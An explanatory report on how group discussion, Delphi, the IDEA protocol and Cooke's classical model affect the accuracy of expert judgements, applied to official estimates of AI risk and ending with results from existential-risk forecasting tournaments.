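*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People had 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again privately.

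Averaging everyone's first estimates cut the error by 52% compared with individual answers. The average of the answers that just four groups agreed on after discussion had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. On questions that nobody had discussed, the crowd's average improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain from discussion.

In a study by Navajas and colleagues, the benefit of discussion came from combining several groups. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first estimates, so a minister who convenes a single panel should not expect much from the agreement itself. Discussion brought people's answers closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel. Averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave 26%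 less error than averaging the same number of estimates from people who had talked to each other.

The groups seem to have reasoned about the questions instead of just averaging their members' estimates. Their answers were more accurate than those produced by seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had decided. They rated averaging their estimates 5 or below on every question.

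The experiment is good evidence that people can expose one another's weak reasoning, at least where reasoning helps. Someone who doesn't know the Eiffel Tower's height can compare it with a building they know, and someone else can point out that the building is taller than they think. A group discussing AI catastrophe has no similar event to compare it with. The experiment also measured errors in estimates of quantities, not the calibration of probabilities.

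### How talk spreads errors

Herding occurs when people follow others' answers instead of using their own information. Suppose officials speak in turn on whether a model is safe to release, and each has private evidence that points the right way two-thirds of the time. If the first two say "safe", the third should say "safe" even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the group never learns what their evidence was. If officials follow their own evidence whenever the earlier answers are evenly split, the group has about a 20% chance of settling on the wrong answer, however large it is. If fifteen officials wrote down their own evidence first and the majority decided, the chance would be 9%, and it would keep falling as more people joined.

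Jan Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated a milder form of herding in 2011. They asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate facts about the country over several rounds and paid them for accuracy. The answers of students who saw other people's estimates between rounds became more alike, but their average did not become more accurate. These students saw only numbers, without reasons, which may be why they did worse than the groups who debated.

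Rank affects whose information the group uses. In the 1950s, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave puzzles to US bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. On one puzzle, crews adopted the right answer more than nine times in ten when the pilot had worked it out, but only about six times in ten when the gunner had. Pilots may also have been better at explaining their answers, so rank may not account for the whole difference.

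Groups also neglect information that only one member holds. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had read all the evidence, about five in six groups chose that candidate. Fewer than a quarter did when each member had read only some of the candidate's good points, although the group together had all of them.

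Groups are more likely to discuss facts that all members know than facts that only one member knows, partly because more people can bring them up. If each person in a group of four independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance. On a panel about AI risk, the fact that only one member knows might be an unpublished test result.

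Discussion can also make like-minded groups more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of residents in each of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their private answers.

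Those questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised on factual questions, and a 2023 study that found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is.

### Teams that forecast world events

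The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence for policymakers, because its questions resembled those that governments ask. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers its first two years, when people forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of others' forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25 people who could share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

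This table gives average Brier scores for people with no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project scored forecasts from 0 to 2, and the scores here are halved. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, and halving puts their scores on the scale used earlier.

| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
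| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| In a team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |

Teams had only a slight advantage at first, but by the last week their score was 29% lower (lower is better), as one would expect if members gradually found and shared useful news. Across the whole tournament the advantage was smaller, about 10% according to Medical Xpress (2015).

People who merely saw others' forecasts also did better than people who did not. This need not conflict with the Swiss experiment, because copying a crowd can bring a poor forecaster closer to the truth without making the crowd's average more accurate.

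Teams were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones in both years, but Mellers and colleagues report better calibration for teams only in the second. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving people more information, and less by teaching them how far to trust it. Team members were also taught to work together and could see how their team ranked, so discussion was only part of what made their situation different.

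The teams did badly at forecasting whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011, a question that matters for judging rare disasters. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 for untrained people working alone. One surprise does not show that the teams' estimates were unreasonable, but it shows that a group with an excellent average record can be further off than its rivals when something unlikely happens.

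### Meetings, Delphi and prediction markets

A discussion format might keep the benefit of exchanging reasons while reducing the social pressure. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested this on 227 students in 44 small groups. Each group estimated ten percentages. For example, they were told that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and estimated the share in 2000.

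Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. In nominal groups, members wrote down estimates, discussed them and then privately wrote new ones. Delphi groups exchanged estimates and comments anonymously by computer. In prediction markets, members gave no reasons and traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Rank for members' confidence in the answers |
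|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 1 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 2 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | 4 |

Delphi's error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but with eleven groups per method, the overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that clearly beat the average of its own members' first estimates. After adjusting an older review, Graefe and Armstrong count three earlier studies in which Delphi was more accurate than unstructured discussion, one in which it was less accurate and two ties.

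The experiment may have favored meetings. The students had no bosses in the room and mostly knew the same things, so they had little reason to defer to rank and little unshared information to miss. The experiment may also have disadvantaged markets, which seem to do better when several members hold useful information. In a field experiment described in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasts.

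Students rated meetings above Delphi for satisfaction and effectiveness, although the meetings had the largest errors. The fact that a meeting felt friendly and productive therefore gives an official little reason to think its conclusion is right.

### When agreement should raise confidence

How much evidence agreement provides depends on how people reached it. Suppose an official starts at 50% on whether a safeguard will fail, and three advisers each say 70%. If each adviser also started at 50% and then found separate evidence, each piece favours failure by 7 to 3. Together they favour it by (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the official should put the chance of failure at about 93%. If two of the advisers deferred to the third, there is only one piece of evidence, and the official should put the chance at 70%.

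The same calculation shows that a group can be right to become more extreme if its members learn that they hold different evidence for the same conclusion. The group becomes too extreme when its members count the same evidence several times.

The Swiss students who saw one another's estimates became more confident as their answers converged, though the group was no more accurate. They appear to have made the mistake of treating agreement as confirmation even though they had helped to produce it.

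In the comparison of four methods, however, the methods ranked in the same order on members' confidence in their answers as on accuracy, though four methods are too few to establish a pattern. The Delphi groups also reported the most disagreement, so their confidence did not come from a feeling of consensus. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that people in the meetings were less confident because they knew that some members had not shared their information.

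Members of a panel on AI risk may narrow the ranges around their estimates simply because they have spent two days agreeing with each other. To check for this, organisers could ask each member for a probability and a range before and after the discussion, and for any new facts that changed their answers. If the ranges shrink and nobody can name a new fact, the extra confidence probably came from the agreement.

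### Whether groups remove framing effects and biases

A conversation can remove a framing effect if people hear considerations that the frame left out. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in 2003 with articles about campaign finance reform in the United States. One article stressed free speech and the other stressed the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue with people who had read the same article, some discussed it in groups that mixed readers of the two articles, and others had no discussion.

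In one study of opinions about a policy, participants read one of two articles that framed the policy differently. The articles pushed opinions in different directions among people who did not talk, and conversation among people who had read the same article did not change this effect. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both articles. Participants might have reached the same views by reading both articles alone, so the benefit may have come more from the variety of information than from conversation. Because opinions about a policy have no correct answer, the study shows that mixed groups can be less susceptible to framing, but not that they are more accurate.

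Groups offer less protection when everyone starts with the same bias. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can push countries towards conflict. People tend to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, to assume a rival meant harm, and to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals, whether a leader made the decision or the members decided as equals.

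More diverse groups were about as biased as the others and slightly more prone to dissent. This is consistent with the result on campaign finance, because Druckman and Nelson gave the members of their mixed groups different information, whereas people from different backgrounds can still share a bias. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a cure-all for bad decisions.

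Voting can even enlarge a shared bias. In the disease problem described earlier, 41% of MPs chose the gamble under one wording and 80% under the other. If five such MPs voted without discussion, a majority would choose it 33% of the time under the first wording and 94% under the second, widening the gap from 39 points to 61. The groups that Kertzer and colleagues studied were no more biased than individuals, so real groups may avoid some of this increase. But a cabinet that hears only one framing of an AI risk should not count on discussion to correct the resulting bias.

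### Arranging a discussion

If everyone writes down an estimate and their main reasons before anyone speaks, the first speaker cannot set off a cascade of agreement, and the group has a record of what each person initially believed. This takes a few minutes and no special expertise, so a minister could ask for it in an ordinary meeting.

Organisers should choose members for what they know as well as for who they are. For AI risk, they could include someone who tests models, someone who has investigated accidents in another industry and a forecaster with a good record, and give each member some different reading.

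A member who has information the others lack also needs a reason to mention it and a fair hearing. The chair could ask each person, starting with the most junior, for one relevant fact that the others may not know. Simply inviting objections is probably less effective, because people may not realise that nobody else has seen their evidence.

Members should then give their final estimates privately instead of negotiating a single number. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, averages of people's private revised estimates were generally more accurate than averages of the groups' agreed answers, though this varied by question. Private answers also let dissenters keep their own estimates without holding up the meeting.

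Forty experts could discuss the question in eight groups of five instead of one large group. Similar estimates from groups that had not spoken to each other would be better evidence than a consensus of all forty.

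## How structured expert elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation builds safeguards such as private estimates and written reasons into a fixed procedure, and the organisers record each step so that others can check it. The oldest of the three best-known versions is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. The IDEA protocol adds an open discussion to Delphi. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

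| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous answers and comments between rounds | Anonymous answers, then one discussion | Often none, sometimes a meeting before private answers |
| Estimates per question | Two or more | Two | Usually one |
| Final figure | Usually the mean or median of the last round | Usually the mean of the second estimates | An average weighted by test scores |

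### Choosing experts and questions

To run an elicitation, a ministry needs a coordinator, a discussion leader and someone to analyse the answers. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people. Groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members, and the extra places allow for dropouts. They would accept anyone who can understand the questions, and look for variety in background and specialism.

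Reputation is a poor guide to judgement. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people about the near future of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy on a topic. The most accurate participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended.

A good question specifies exactly what observation would settle it. One of the reef questions asked how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish the Australian Institute of Marine Science would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef in 2016. Unlike "Is the reef in danger?", this question specifies the place, the year, the method and who does the counting. Careful wording is not always enough. The researchers could not score a question about stranded turtles because the data collection method changed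 during the study.

Sometimes nobody will be able to make the observation in time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing a measurement or experiment that would be possible in principle and asking experts to predict its result.

### IDEA's four-part question

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the first step, experts research each question separately. They may consult anyone outside the panel but not one another. Organisers usually hold back their own background material until the discussion, because experts' estimates tend to stay too close to any figure they see first.

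For a quantity, each expert then answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about how the value could be surprisingly low or high before they give a best estimate. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst rescaled their ranges than when they had to give a range for a fixed level.

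Rescaling allows the panel to compare ranges. If *L*, *U* and *B* are the lowest, highest and best estimates, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, then:

Lower end = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

Upper end = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 60, a best estimate of 30 and a confidence of 60%. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60 = 1.5, which gives 15 to 75. This method is simple, but the new range is probably too narrow. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the right factor would be about 1.95. Experts see the rescaled range and can correct it in the next round, but some may not.

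For the probability of a single event, organisers drop the fourth question and ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates, because many people find it confusing to be asked how confident they are in a probability. But nobody can later check whether such a range was too narrow, because the event either happens or doesn't.

### Feedback, discussion and revision

The analyst then sends the panel a chart of everyone's answers, labelled with code names, and the reasons they gave. The facilitator asks what could make the true value unusually high or low and clears up different readings of the question. The panel does not have to agree. Afterwards, each member privately gives a second estimate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues, cites evidence that sharing information in this way makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate.

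The starfish question shows that discussion can correct a large error. In one group, all but one member gave a best estimate of 0.5 starfish per tow or fewer, but the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion, but the group had to ask the person with the extreme answer to find out whether they had made a mistake or knew something important.

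Hemming and colleagues advise reporting every expert's final estimate next to the pooled one, so that readers can see how much the panel disagreed.

### Seed questions and the classical model

In the classical model, experts also answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts usually give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

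The calibration score measures how well the expert meets this standard. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. If there are *N* seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a bin and *p* is the share that should have, the analyst adds up the four bins to calculate:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better, unlike with Brier scores.

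An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the share *r* of the whole scale that each bin covers and calculates Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). The information score is the average of these sums over all the questions.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo answer ten seed questions, each of which asks for a percentage. To keep the arithmetic short, the analyst uses the full scale from 0 to 100, and every range sits in the middle of it. (Standard practice is to use a scale that just covers the experts' answers and the truth, plus a small margin.)

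| Expert | Width of 90% range | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 points | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 43% |
| Ben | 30 points | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.249 | 57% |
| Cleo | 10 points | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get zero weight. The analyst normally picks the cut-off that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions. Here the cut-off is 0.05, which excludes Cleo, whose ranges missed six of the ten answers. Ben gets more weight than Ada because his ranges were half as wide and missed only one more answer. Cleo's ranges were the narrowest, but this would not have helped her much even without a cut-off, because calibration scores can differ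 by a factor of hundreds and so usually affect the weights far more than information scores do.

### Turning several estimates into one

Suppose the three experts estimate the chance that sea level will rise more than a metre by 2100. Ada says 20%, Ben says 5% and Cleo says 0.1%.

| Pooling rule | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 8.4% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 5% |
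| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each probability into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply them, take the cube root and turn the result back into a probability | 2.3% |
| Performance weights | 43% of Ada's figure plus 57% of Ben's | 11% |

The highest result is about five times the lowest, even though every rule uses the same estimates. The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If Cleo had said 0.0001%, the mean would still be about 8.3% and the median 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.24%. That drop is reasonable if Cleo has strong evidence that such a rise is nearly impossible, but not if she is overconfident. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the estimates, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

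Analysts who pool forecasts with a geometric mean apply it to odds because applying it to raw probabilities can give incoherent answers. If two experts give an event chances of 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 10%. Their chances for the event not happening are 99% and 1%, which also pool to about 10%, so the two pooled probabilities add up to only about 20% instead of 100%. Pooling the odds gives 50% for each.

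Pooling experts' ranges by averaging their ends can give a misleading result. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. It is better to average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value, which produces a wide distribution that reflects their disagreement. However, most applications of the IDEA protocol average the ends. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this but still recommend it for now, because participants understand it and it doesn't require assumptions about the shape of each expert's probability distribution.

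The method used to combine experts' judgments also affects the single best estimate. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Averaging their median estimates gave 533, while averaging their probability distributions gave a median close to the true answer of 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians produced errors 46% larger than averaging the distributions with equal weights.

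### How often the ranges contain the truth

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Their *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke treat a calibration score below 0.05 as a failure. The pooled answers passed in 32 of the 33 studies when the analyst averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, but failed in 18 when the analyst averaged the ends of the experts' ranges instead.

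This suggests that combining experts properly can remove much of their overconfidence, even if nobody knows which of them are good. But the test is lenient when it uses only about ten seed questions, as was typical. An expert whose 90% ranges contained only six of the ten answers would score 0.10 and pass, if the misses were evenly split between too high and too low. The high failure rate among individuals is therefore more informative than the high pass rate among pools.

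The test may still somewhat overstate the individual failures, because it assumes the seed questions are independent. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year. A single worldwide surge could have made a well-calibrated expert wrong about all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05, but the figure would have been 53% if every set of seed questions had been equivalent to half as many independent ones.

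The reef study asked participants, before and after discussion, for ranges that should contain the truth 80% of the time. The researchers made each group's range by averaging the ends of its members' ranges. The typical group's ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, an improvement of one question out of the 13 scored. There was no control group, so people might have improved just as much by thinking again on their own. Before the discussion, the groups were no better calibrated than their typical member, which fits Cooke's criticism of averaging ranges this way.

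### The dispute over performance weights

An analyst can easily give experts good weights after seeing their answers. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and tests the pooled answer on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and repeated the test for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later found that performance weights won in 42 of a larger set of 49 studies.

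Earlier results were less clear. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other. The weighted average then gives the missing toss a 32% chance of tails, compared with 50% under equal weights. Removing a toss that landed heads has the reverse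 effect. The example shows that the bias is real, but not how Clemen's comparison would have come out without it.

Another objection concerns how performance weighting and equal weighting are compared. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and judged the results by calibration times information, the same formula that determines the weights. Cross-validation avoids reusing the questions but keeps the formula. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on that formula. In 74% of about 75 million test predictions, the middle of the performance-weighted distribution was closer to the truth than the middle of the equally weighted one.

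Performance weights had no advantage in calibration. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither score suggests poor calibration, but each test used so few questions that it had little chance of detecting a problem. Performance weights did better overall because they gave narrower ranges. In the 33 earlier studies, they provided about twice as much information as equal weights, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore average the distributions equally and skip testing the experts. Performance weights are worth the extra work if a narrower range might change the decision.

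Experts seem to differ in ability. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts had also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was there in 20.

Deciding how strongly to favour the best experts is harder. In Calleo's simulations, the standard cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and the combined estimates were little or no better than equal weighting on new questions. Without the cut-off, weighting reduced a standard measure of error by 13–19%. The experts were artificial, but policymakers should still ask how many people's judgements a "panel estimate" reflects.

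### What the procedures cannot fix

Skill at answering seed questions, even ones from the right field, may not carry over to forecasting outcomes that are decades away or have no precedent. Other short-term tests of forecasters have the same weakness.

The choice of seed questions can also determine which experts' judgments count in the panel's combined estimate. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible group of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, that weight ranged from 0% to 100% of the total.

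Delphi and IDEA have a different weakness, which is that estimates can converge because participants follow the group rather than new evidence. There was little sign of this on the reef panels, where the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. About two-thirds of individuals' changes were improvements. But when a group's average changed, it improved only about half the time, so revision alone is not good evidence that a panel's estimate has become more accurate.

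Panels also take time. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, with at most 20 to 30 questions. The reef study needed only emails, electronic forms and a conference call, but 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round. The classical model also requires seed questions and often individual interviews, and Cooke and colleagues consider qualified analysts the hardest thing to find. Shorter exercises can yield few usable answers. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 experts to a two-hour workshop on AI and malware. They got complete answers from seven and had to discard the responses of two people who had misread the question.

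### What officials do with the estimates

One of the longest records of officials using elicited estimates comes from the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Cooke and colleagues describe the classical model as a key procedure for supporting decisions there during the eruption of 1995 to 2018. Officials had an unusually good chance to learn how far to trust the panel, because similar questions came up repeatedly and many of the answers could soon be checked against what the volcano did. Their long use of the estimates suggests that they valued them, but it doesn't show that their own beliefs became better calibrated.

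According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them. Seed questions could have provided at least some validation. But Cooke and colleagues also warn that officials are unlikely to adopt a method they can't explain to their superiors.

Recipients can also change the result without noticing. In 2015, two researchers re-analysed experts' estimates of sea-level rise from a study that had used the classical model. Colson and Cooke say that the researchers doing the re-analysis unwittingly averaged the ends of the experts' ranges, the method that tends to produce overconfident answers. If specialists can make this mistake with the full data, a minister who receives one pooled number is unlikely to spot it. With only a few more lines, a note could give Ada's 20%, Ben's 5%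 and Cleo's 0.1% next to the pooled 11%, and explain why Cleo's answer didn't count.

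## What expert elicitation has produced on AI risk

Since 2022, researchers have used versions of these procedures to ask several panels of experts about AI risk. One group's typical estimate can be more than a hundred times another's. The gap reflects real disagreement as well as differences in whom the organisers invited and what they asked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October. Its 169 participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

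The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

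Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. They also never got to know their team, which consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant thought comment threads were unsuited to complex subjects and wanted to set up calls. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading.

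People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Disagreement about how AI systems work would not easily explain why estimates for nuclear war differ too. Some participants may have thought that AI makes the other dangers worse, but part of the pattern probably comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone would not change.

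About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so a minister who hears that "experts" put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% should know that a differently recruited group might have given another figure.

### How 38 of the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The other asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

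| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Calibrated forecasters should underestimate technological progress about as often as they overestimate it. If these figures are the chances that each group gave to AI doing at least this well, a calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many unrelated technologies. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters were much further off. But the four outcomes are not independent tests, because language models improved faster than expected and anyone who missed that was likely to miss on all four.

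Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

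Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

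Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters could have. Even the median did not outperform the rule that extended the trend. An official who receives a forecast of AI progress could reasonably ask what extending the trend would give, and why the panel's forecast differs.

Short-run accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk, so the experts' better results on AI benchmarks do not confirm their 3% estimate for extinction. Short-run skill may still be relevant, however. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for some of the differences between people's scores and would hide a modest correlation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this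 a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, also covers it.

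The organisers recruited eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, everyone read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

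A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, as well as a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

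The groups closed about 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale of odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. The gap also shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but that figure overstates how much closer they came. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3 and a 0.10% chance is odds of 1 to 999, so at the start a typical sceptic would have needed evidence favouring catastrophe by 333 to 1 to adopt the concerned view. By the end, the sceptic would still have needed evidence of 208 to 1.

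Persuasion does not explain all of that movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

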